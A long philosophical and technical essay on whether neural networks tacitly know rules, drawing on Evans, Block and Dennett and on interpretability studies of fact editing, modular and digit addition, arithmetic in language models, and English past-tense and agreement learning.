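This works better for facts than for rules with rare exceptions. Different wordings of a question about the Eiffel Tower should all get the same answer, so it helps if the network treats them alike. But 1896 and 1900 are also close by most measures, and only 1896 is a leap year under the Gregorian rule. A mechanism engaged only by nearness will tend to treat 1900 like its neighbours, so something must also separate the exception from the cases around it.

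Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical paths. Much of her argument depends on experiments in which researchers edited facts in a model. These experiments provide most of her evidence for identical paths, and she also uses them to show causal systematicity.

### Editing the location of the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues first tried to find where a language model stores a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its internal activity until it no longer predicted "Paris". They then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This method, causal tracing, pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They proposed that these layers work like a dictionary, where the subject of the sentence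 is the key and its properties are the value.

Meng and colleagues next tested whether they could change an entry. Their method, ROME, calculates a new value for a subject and adjusts the weights in one layer so that the subject retrieves it. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should output "Rome" when prompted for the Tower's location. They also measured *generalisation*, whether the new answer appeared when they reworded the prompt, and *specificity*, whether unrelated answers stayed the same. According to Budding, both were high but not perfect. In one example, a model edited to place the Tower in Berlin also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

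This is close to the revision test for Evans's speakers. If the model had stored each wording separately, editing one should have left the others unchanged. Budding concludes that the edited layer acts as a kind of causal common factor, and that the evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models is compelling but preliminary.

Later work weakens this conclusion. Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the results in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), but found that edits in other layers worked about as well. Causal tracing did not predict which layer would be best to edit. The network may store the fact in several places, as Budding suggests, or the edit may create a new route to "Rome" that overrides whatever used to produce "Paris". In the second case, a successful edit shows that the new answers have a common cause, but not whether the old ones did.

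Others have tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers about what follows from that fact. An edit that makes one man the son of another, for example, should also change the answer to who his siblings are. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits in this way and found that the editing methods often failed to produce consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could usually recall the new fact but did very badly on questions that required combining it with another. Asked who the British prime minister's spouse is, a model edited to name a new prime minister might still give the previous one's spouse.

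The edits seem to have changed one part of what the models used and left other parts alone. The models may also fail such questions because they are bad at combining facts in general, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since they did better when the new fact was in the prompt and could then draw at least some of its consequences. The Brandenburg Gate example shows that an edit can spread, but the later tests suggest that it often doesn't.

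A network's answers about the Eiffel Tower may therefore have a common cause over a narrow range of questions but not over a wider one. The evidence for a shared mechanism is fairly good across different wordings of "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", but much weaker when the range includes everything else that depends on the Tower's location, such as the language spoken nearby or the local currency.

Budding notes that Meng and colleagues studied an early model, GPT-J, and thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in newer models because they perform better. But newer models could also perform better because they have memorised more.

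### Whether a common cause is knowledge

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was knowledge in the ordinary sense. As Wright presents his argument, a rat that becomes ill after eating a poisonous food learns to avoid it, and saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to the facts about its behaviour. A person who believes this could use the belief in many ways, depending on what else she believes and wants. She could keep the food away from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance.

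A speaker uses the state corresponding to an axiom about *a* only to understand sentences containing *a*. Wright asks what desire combines with this state to produce that understanding, and what else the state might produce if the desire were different, but he finds no answer.

The philosopher Stephen Stich had drawn a similar distinction in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), using the word "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them, and they can combine almost any belief with others to reach new conclusions. They typically cannot report or become conscious of subdoxastic states, which are also largely cut off from such inferences.

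Stich's example is a grammatical rule that a speaker's brain uses but that she has never heard of. Suppose she believes that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though her brain uses the rule. A linguist who believed the rule explicitly could draw that conclusion at once. In another example, men judged a woman more attractive in a photograph where an experimenter had enlarged her pupils, but they generally couldn't identify the difference. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, yet a man who noticed that her earlobes were larger in that photograph would be unlikely to infer that several of her features were larger.

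The post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* draws the strongest conclusion from this, that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge". The evidence from learning, loss and revision may show which theory matches the speaker's causal structure, but she still doesn't grasp the theory's concepts or have reasons for its axioms.

That seems a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't affect the distinction between one mechanism and many. It also implies that a network could have a common mechanism for addition and still be unable to state the rule or spot a mistake in someone else's sum. When a fact in a model is edited, the change spreads poorly, which looks a little like Stich's isolation, although a fact that a model can report and sometimes reason with is less isolated than a rule of grammar.

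Evans's view also restricts which errors can count as slips. A person who knows a rule explicitly may break it because she didn't think of it in time. Evans held that this explanation makes no sense for tacit knowledge, because the speaker never brings the rule to mind.

### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known counterexample to the idea that if a system always gives the right answers, it doesn't matter how it gets them. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. In Block's example, a huge team of programmers lists every one in which at least one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next sentence.

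The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its replies display only the intelligence of its programmers. He compares it with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones may play brilliantly, but we stop crediting him with the skill once we know his method. Block argued only that some ways of producing the right answers rule out intelligence, and did not require an intelligent machine to work as people do.

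A speaker who has memorised Evans's hundred sentences is a small version of Block's machine. She knows what each sentence means but lacks the rule for combining words. The machine also shows a limit of testing for revision through conversation. Its list covers whole conversations, so it could include sensible replies to someone who announces that *a* now stands for Harry. For the rest of the hour, the machine would appear to have revised ten sentences at once. But changing one stored entry would show that the others do not depend on it.

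No one could build Block's machine in practice, so behaviour is more informative than his argument suggests. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. If a network with a million weights adds almost all of these pairs correctly, it can't have a separate entry for each sum, so many sums must share some of their causes. But we can't tell from its size whether it uses one general method or several thousand partial ones.

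### Dennett's noisy patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more permissive standard. He considered pictures of black and white bars with some of the dots changed at random. We could describe such a picture exactly by recording every dot, but if few dots have changed, it is shorter to say "bars" and list the exceptions. Dennett held that a pattern is real when some description of the data is more efficient than recording each piece, even if the pattern is imperfect. He applied this to beliefs, which we attribute to people because this lets us predict their behaviour quite well, though not perfectly.

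By this standard, rare failures need not prevent us from attributing a rule to a system. Suppose a system calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year. Recording its answers for a 400-year cycle takes 400 binary digits. Someone who already has the Gregorian rule can instead give the rule and list the three exceptions, using about nine digits for each. Because this description is much shorter, the Gregorian rule is a real pattern in the system's answers.

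But the Julian rule is simpler and has no exceptions. Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own rate of error, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. So his standard can justify using a rule for prediction without showing that the system has that rule rather than another.

A useful test for whether errors are noise is whether a short clause can describe them. The network that fails to carry after 9999 gets about 810,000 of the 8.1 billion five-digit sums wrong, and one short clause describes all of these errors. A network with faulty hardware might make just as many, but nobody could describe them much more briefly than by listing them. If a short clause covers the exceptions, the rule with that clause added describes the answers better than the original rule, and we can use it to predict where the next error will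 occur. If the errors are random, the original rule remains the best description available.

A standard based only on patterns in behaviour would also credit Block's machine with knowing any rule its conversations fit. Dennett's approach works well for predicting a system in familiar conditions. The mechanism matters more when we want to predict what the system will do after an engineer changes it, or in cases unlike those that revealed the pattern.

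### A criterion for tacit knowledge

A stricter criterion can combine Davies's conditions with the test of revision. A system tacitly knows a rule over a stated domain if:

- its inputs and outputs stand for the things the rule is about;
- one mechanism helps to produce the rule's answer in every case in the domain, unless something interferes;
- the cases share some feature, exact or approximate, that engages this mechanism;
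- changing what the mechanism holds changes all of those answers as the changed rule would require, and leaves unrelated answers alone.

The last condition excludes the nutrient grid. It also addresses a difficulty with Block's machine, where a single search procedure is a common cause of every reply. Altering that procedure would disrupt the conversations without revising any particular rule.

"One mechanism" still needs interpretation. Networks often have several layers that do similar work, and having a backup copy of a rule seems a poor reason to deny that a network knows it. Wright suggested that we could explain how pigeons find their way home by writing a program that would guide a device home, then working out how the bird embodies it. He saw no general reason why each part of the program should correspond to exactly one state of the brain, but he admitted that "embody" needed clarification.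 If any arrangement that produces the right answers embodies the program, the criterion requires only conformity to the rule. Alexander Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) argues that Wright's proposal presupposes Davies's requirement that a theory mirror the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities. Backup copies seem acceptable if they all cover the same cases and the network gives the changed answers once an engineer has changed every copy. A thousand components that each cover a different handful of cases are harder to count as one mechanism.

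The criterion also doesn't specify the size of the domain. If the domain is small enough, almost any system meets the criterion. For example, if the domain is only the sentence *Fa*, a memorised answer to *Fa* is a common cause of everything the speaker does in that domain. Researchers should therefore choose the domain before they test the system, and base it on the rule they care about.

We can't specify as a percentage how much of that domain the mechanism must cover. The Gregorian leap-year rule differs from the Julian one only in its rare century exception. In contrast, a speaker of Evans's language who misunderstands *Fa* because she once misheard it might still know every word and the rule of combination.

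If a mechanism covers everything except the edge cases, the system tacitly knows the rule over that smaller domain but not over the full one. It may still be close to knowing the whole rule. Sometimes the mechanism would give the right answer, but the unusual input fails to activate it, as when a speaker hears the name *a* in an accent she doesn't recognise. Researchers could test for this by activating the mechanism directly. If it gives the right answer, the system needs to learn to recognise the case; otherwise, the mechanism itself lacks something the rule requires.

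## Networks that add: exact algorithms, missing carries and collapse on long numbers

Addition is a convenient rule for testing these criteria because anyone can work out the right answer and we know in advance which sums are hard. Researchers have also analyzed the internal workings of several networks that add, so we can compare the networks' answers with how they compute them.

### Addition on a circle

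In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training problems right but did badly on the unseen ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

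The network had learned to add by rotation. It places each number *a* on a circle at an angle *wa*, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. It then combines two numbers with the standard formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

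The numbers are easier on a clock face, where addition is modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, and the formulas give the same result. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is an angle of 30°, or 1 o'clock. The candidate answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7 gets −1.

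With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to separate them reliably. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the number after it gets about −2. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of circles to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others.

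A probe might find circles that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with the trigonometric expressions thought to describe them, and accuracy did not change.

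This is strong evidence that all the sums have a common cause. The domain is finite, so a tester can check every question, including every edge case. The evidence on revision is weaker because the researchers removed and replaced parts of the mechanism but did not try to change the rule it computes.

During training, the rotation mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still scored poorly on unseen sums. Memorised answers masked the mechanism, and the score rose only when a penalty on large weights removed them. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies, the error began to fall well before the whole network's did. A tester at pass 9,000 would have seen a network that failed most new sums, although much of the mechanism for solving them had already formed.

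### The same sums by another method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. The other lacked the usual attention mechanism, which controls how much each input to a transformer contributes and lets the transformer multiply inputs together. This second network used a method they call the Pizza.

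The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8 all sum to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the line identifies the answer. The method breaks down for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 12 and the second to 10. This weakness appears in the formula for the score:

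|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is 0 for opposite numbers. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When the researchers left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got every sum right. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

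Quine doubted that we could tell which of two equivalent grammars was in a speaker's head. These two networks use different methods that give the same answers, and there is good evidence of which network uses which. But both networks have the same rule, and an unfamiliar method is no reason to deny that a network knows how to add.

It is harder to say whether the Pizza network meets the requirement of a single mechanism, since no single circle handles all the sums reliably. But every circle contributes to every sum, and the network adds their scores, so it is more like one mechanism with several parts than a collection of separate methods. The number of algorithms also depends on how closely we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single abstract algorithm behind such variants.

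### Carries through a run of nines

A network that adds modulo 113 can receive each number as a single symbol, but ordinary addition has no largest number, so a general method has to work digit by digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers after training on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. It wrote its answers from left to right, which makes carrying difficult because the first digit written can depend on the units.

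For each digit of the answer, the network used three columns. It added the two digits in that digit's column and checked whether the next column to the right produced a carry. It also checked whether that next column summed to 9 and the column to its right produced a carry, which would then pass through. This is enough for 45 + 55 = 100. It fails for 445 + 555 = 1,000, where the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that sum to 9.

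Such sums are rare. Two random digits sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. In a five-digit sum, the chance that the units produce a carry and the other four columns all sum to 9 is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045%. A network that failed only on those sums would score above 99.99% on a random test.

| The network fails if a carry must pass through | Accuracy on random five-digit sums | Chance that 1,000 random sums reveal no failure |
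|---|---|---|
| at least one column summing to 9 | 82.6% | practically zero |
| at least two in a row | 98.65% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| at least three in a row | 99.91% | 41% |
| four in a row | 99.9955% | 96% |

The one-layer network belongs in the second row. A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that a network of this kind got 12,621 sums in a million wrong, an accuracy of 98.74%. This is close to the 98.65% that the three-column method predicts. But the paper also reports that the network answers 555 + 446 with 0901, while the three-column method gives 0001. A network would produce 0901 if it couldn't pass a carry through even one column that adds up to 9, but then it would fail on about 17% of sums. The proposed mechanism is therefore better at predicting which sums the network gets wrong than at predicting the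 wrong answers it gives.

The network makes these errors when nothing interferes with its usual method, so they are not slips. They are also systematic, because the network ignores any carry from more than two columns away. The researchers tried to fill this gap in the rule with more examples of long carries, which made training faster but did not reduce the final loss. Adding attention heads, the components that move information between positions, did not reduce it either. The smallest network that solved the problem had two layers. The one-layer network seems to have lacked the means to compute long carries, however many examples it saw.

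### Exact addition with a second layer

The two-layer networks that Quirke and colleagues trained sort each column into one of three states. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 8 or less does not. A column whose digits sum to 9 produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens each sum to 9, but the units sum to 11 and produce a carry. The tens therefore produce a carry, and so do the hundreds, so the answer starts with 1. This method is correct for numbers of any length.

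Most of the two-layer addition networks made between zero and three errors in a million sums of up to 13 digits. The researchers checked whether these networks used the three-state method by looking for parts that did each of its steps. They found the full set in all 27 accurate networks that could add, including some that could also subtract, although the attention heads that did each step varied between networks. In a five-digit network, they kept the activity of the 48 parts they had identified, out of 152, and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random parts instead. It retained 62% in a harsher version of the test, which replaced the other parts' activity with values from different sums.

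They studied four networks in more detail. Swapping in a different carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it, but no single part was necessary, because several parts supplied the same carry. Someone disabling the parts one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a similar division of labour in other small networks, where the first layer mostly added digits and the second handled carries.

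The mechanism matters more as numbers get longer. In about 4.5 of every ten billion random ten-digit sums, a carry passes from the units through all nine remaining columns. A test of a million random sums will almost certainly contain no such case, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the network can handle one. Testing deliberately chosen sums, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, gives much better evidence, and so does finding that the network passes carries along by the same steps however long the run is.

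There is a good case that these networks tacitly know addition, but only for numbers of the length they were built for, although the three-state method works for numbers of any length.

### Heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, which isn't chosen to include many long carries. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models, including Meta's Llama3-8B. This model processes each number up to 1,000 as one token, or unit of text, so its input isn't split into digit columns.

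One of their examples is 226 − 68, which is 158. A neuron in the model becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each pattern fits many answers, but together the neurons raise the score of 158 the most. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to calculate correctly. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern.

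They then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums. When the model answered incorrectly, there was no shortage of relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. These mistakes seem to happen when a wrong answer gets slightly more support than the right one, unlike the one-layer adder's mistakes, for which we can name the missing clause.

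Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorisation. They acknowledge that they chose the pattern types themselves and that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more unified mechanism in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A group of 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in one layer, does most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons use circular representations of numbers, as in the small network that adds modulo 113, but these circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic.

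When the researchers disabled the 28 neurons, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons of that type in the same layer lowered it only to 86%. The researchers also moved internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months, about as reliably as it normally answered such questions. Activity from the question about August often made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. This comes close to the test of revision, because changing the stored sum changes the answer in the right way in several different tasks.

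The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum leaves a certain remainder after division by 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but it can be part of an algorithm together with neurons for the other remainders and the other circles. The same 28 neurons are also used in four tasks, so "heuristics" is a poor description of how this model adds small numbers, even if it uses others as well.

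The circles alone cannot distinguish numbers that differ by 100, because all six periods divide 100. For example, 14 and 114 occupy the same place on every circle. In the experiments that moved activity from months to sums, the model sometimes answered 114 where 14 was expected. Something else must supply the hundreds, and Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons that help with large numbers.

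Their method can also show that an error lies outside addition. The model gets some questions about months wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. When the researchers moved the activity from these questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month (June). A defender needs this kind of independent evidence before calling an error a slip.

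### Longer numbers

The first column step in a 21-digit sum is the same as in a 20-digit one, so someone who can add the shorter numbers should be able to add the longer ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026), which applies Kripke's argument about quus to language models, tested this by giving several models additional training on sums up to a fixed length.

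| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

A constant chance of error in each column could not produce such a sudden collapse. The labels in the last row show which digits belong in the same column and give no information about carrying, yet they restore much of the accuracy on longer numbers, so some of the failures probably came from losing track of the digits rather than from adding them incorrectly. Barman and colleagues accept that their test doesn't fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

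They also looked for the sum inside the models. After ordinary training on sums, a probe could read the last digit of each number from Llama-3.2-1B's activity with at least 87% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7%, barely better than guessing. Training that made numerical information more explicit raised this to 84.8%. Accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

### A rule the model has but does not use

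In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put the rule for addition in the prompt. The model had to add the last digits of both numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, remove those two last digits and repeat. It also had to write down the state of the calculation after each step. On 100 problems at each length, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90% right with five-digit numbers but only 39% with 35-digit numbers.

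That fall alone does not show that the model failed to follow the rule. Suppose a careful person has a small, constant chance of a slip in each column and gets 90% of five-digit sums right. That person would get about 48% of 35-digit sums right (0.9⁷), and the model's 39% is not far below that. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, where the same calculation predicts 25%, so occasional slips explain its results much less well.

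Qwen3-32B's written steps show that only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came from a correct execution of the rule. Over all lengths, the model removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its new carry was right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same value. The digit it added to the answer was right in 14.2% of steps. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, for example, the steps led to 100,000, but the model then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

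An appendix to the paper reports no correct executions even under more lenient scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. By either count, the model produced most of its correct sums in some other way.

The rule still helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39% right when it had the rule, compared with 26% when asked only for the sum and 14% when asked to work step by step. Writing out the shrinking numbers may have helped it keep track of the digits, although the experiment did not test this. The model was given the full rule and copied the form of the procedure, but it fell short of explicit knowledge because its answers did not depend on the steps.

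These results do not show what the best AI systems of late 2026 can do. The models in the experiment are older and weaker, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode.

### Written working and calculators

Writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve a network's addition. According to Quirke and colleagues, MathGLM, a specialised model with only 10 million weights, added integers with 100% accuracy by working step by step. Barman and colleagues studied a different rule, training small networks to check whether every number in a sequence was positive. Networks that learned to record whether all the numbers so far were positive stayed accurate on longer sequences than those that learned to give only the final answer, but they eventually failed too.

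If a model's answer depends on its written steps, we should credit the rule to the model and those steps together, much as we do for a person who can multiply large numbers only on paper. A tester could check for this dependence by changing one carry in the steps and seeing whether the final sum changes to match. The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that its answers would often stay the same.

If a model writes a line of Python to add two numbers, the Python interpreter does the addition. Its integers have no fixed maximum length, so it can handle long numbers and long carries. The model and interpreter together can then be said to know addition over an enormous domain. The model's part is to recognise that the question calls for addition, copy the numbers into the code and report the result.

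When a model uses a tool to add, the edge cases shift from carrying to copying. If the model drops a digit while copying a 35-digit number into the tool, the tool will correctly add the wrong numbers, and the error won't show whether the model itself can carry. A claim that "the AI can add" should therefore specify whether it covers the model alone or the model with the tool, particularly if the tool may not always be available.

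### Low average error and exact learning

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect gaps like the missing carries. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on inputs drawn from some distribution. They argue that achieving this does not imply success at exact learning, which requires the right answer to every input, and they prove lower bounds on how many examples a statistical learner needs to do reasonably well at exact learning. Some of these bounds depend on the rule and the training distribution, and they apply to transformers trained by the usual methods.

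A network that fails only when a carry passes through nine columns of a ten-digit sum has such a small average error that training does almost nothing to correct the failure.

Ordinary training may still produce an exact rule. The network that added modulo 113 saw less than a third of the possible sums and learned a method that worked for nearly all the rest. Quirke and colleagues got their accurate column adders by drawing 60% of the training sums from known hard cases. That solution requires someone to know the hard cases beforehand, so it can't be used for a rule whose exceptions nobody has listed.

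Exact performance is too strict a condition for knowing a rule, since people who know how to add still make mistakes. But we can require the mechanism to cover every case, even if noise or copying errors make some answers wrong.

### Proofs from a mechanism

Ideally, we would prove that a mechanism covers every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross and colleagues (2024), develops a method for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This is easy for the 12,769 sums modulo 113, laborious for the 10 billion sums of five-digit numbers, and infeasible for the roughly 10⁴⁰ sums of 20-digit numbers.

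An explanation of how a network works can shorten the work of checking its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers use the explanation to write a program that checks the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Suppose a network is meant to find the largest of several numbers, and the explanation is that it attends most to the largest and copies it. The program can check how strongly the weights favour larger numbers, and how reliably they copy each one, without running the network on every combination of numbers. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the guarantee will be weak, so the strength of the guarantee also measures how good the explanation is.

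Gross and colleagues tried this on small one-layer transformers that found the largest number in a list, and better understanding did lead to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network departs from any neat explanation in many small ways that follow no pattern. These departures may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all favour the wrong answer, so the guaranteed accuracy can be much lower than the real one.

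A proof that a network gets at least 99.99% of random five-digit sums right would still allow it to fail every time a carry passes through four columns whose digits add up to 9. Researchers would need a separate guarantee for those sums, which they could get by testing all 450,000 of them. For ten-digit numbers, the corresponding carry through nine columns occurs in 45 billion sums, so a proof based on how the network computes sums could save a great deal of work.

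## Grammar in neural networks: when an error counts as a slip

Children follow most of the rules of their language within a few years, without anyone stating them, but they still make mistakes as adults. Linguists therefore had to decide which errors count against a speaker's knowledge of a rule long before the question arose for neural networks. The first big dispute about a network's grammatical errors concerned the English past tense.

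### "Throwed", "ated" and "pang"

The regular English past tense has three spoken endings, and the verb's last sound determines which one is used. Verbs ending in a *t* or *d* sound gain a syllable, as in "patted". Other verbs take a *d* sound if their last sound is voiced, as in "sagged", and a *t* sound if it isn't, as in "sacked". The psychologist Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children extend the pattern to invented words, so they can't simply have memorised each form.

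In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned past tenses without any explicit rule, and argued that people might not need one either. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) explains how it worked. The network represented each verb as a set of overlapping triples of sounds, so that "cat" would become start-*c*-*a*, *c*-*a*-*t* and *a*-*t*-end. It described each triple by features, such as whether a sound was a vowel, and a single layer of weights converted the verb's features into those of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland then picked the closest match from candidates they had chosen by hand, such as "broke", "brake" and "braked" for "break". They used 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular.

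Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a rebuttal in 1988. They estimated that the network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs, and they thought its errors were unlike children's. It turned "eat" into "ated" and "ping" into "pang". Children say "comed", but they rarely say "camed" and rarely give a regular verb an irregular past. Pinker and Prince also showed that the triples lost information. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same triples. They proposed that people have a rule for regular verbs and memorise the exceptions.

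On that theory, "comed" is evidence that a child has the rule, because she has applied it to a verb whose irregular form she hasn't mastered. "Pang" suggests that the network was copying similar-sounding verbs such as "sing".

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the experiment with a modern network that reads and writes words one sound at a time. They trained it on 80% of 4,039 verbs. In the final test, it got 98.9% of the regular verbs right, but only 28.6% of the irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs does not count against the network, since a learner could not use a rule to work out that the past tense of "throw" is "threw". Every error on an irregular verb was a regular form, such as "throwed". A few errors on regular verbs are harder to explain, including "thun" as the past tense of "thin" and "drooled" as the past tense of "drawl".

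The match with human speakers was weaker. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, retrained the network from different random starting weights and compared its answers on invented verbs with people's. For regular forms, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 depending on the starting weights. Even when they treated 50 trained networks as 50 speakers, an older program with explicit rules fitted the human answers better.

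These results are compatible, because a system can have a rule without having it in the way people do. The network's success with new regular verbs is good evidence that it learned something general, while Corkery and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't treat unfamiliar verbs as people do. Kirov and Cotterell set aside whether the network used rules, and they could not tell whether it processed regular and irregular verbs by separate routes.

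### Agreement with a distant subject

Later researchers turned to a rule that depends on the structure of a whole sentence. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, so we say "the key is" but "the keys are". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it can draw the verb into the wrong form.

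In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether an LSTM could learn that a verb agrees with its subject in number. An LSTM is a network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running record of the words so far. They trained theirs on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences, each cut off just before a verb, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

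The LSTM was wrong in only 0.83% of test sentences. But a network that saw only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2%, so most sentences hardly tested the rule. The LSTM's error rate rose to 4.1% with one attractor and to 17.6% with four. Always matching the verb to the nearest noun would have given the wrong answer in every one of these sentences with attractors, so the LSTM had learned something better than that heuristic.

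The network had not learned the whole rule, though. In sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause came before the verb and 9.9% when one did, as in "The landmarks that this article lists here are". The rate was 25% when the clause lacked the word "that". Leaving out "that" doesn't change which noun is the subject, so the network seems to have relied partly on a word that usually accompanies the structure.

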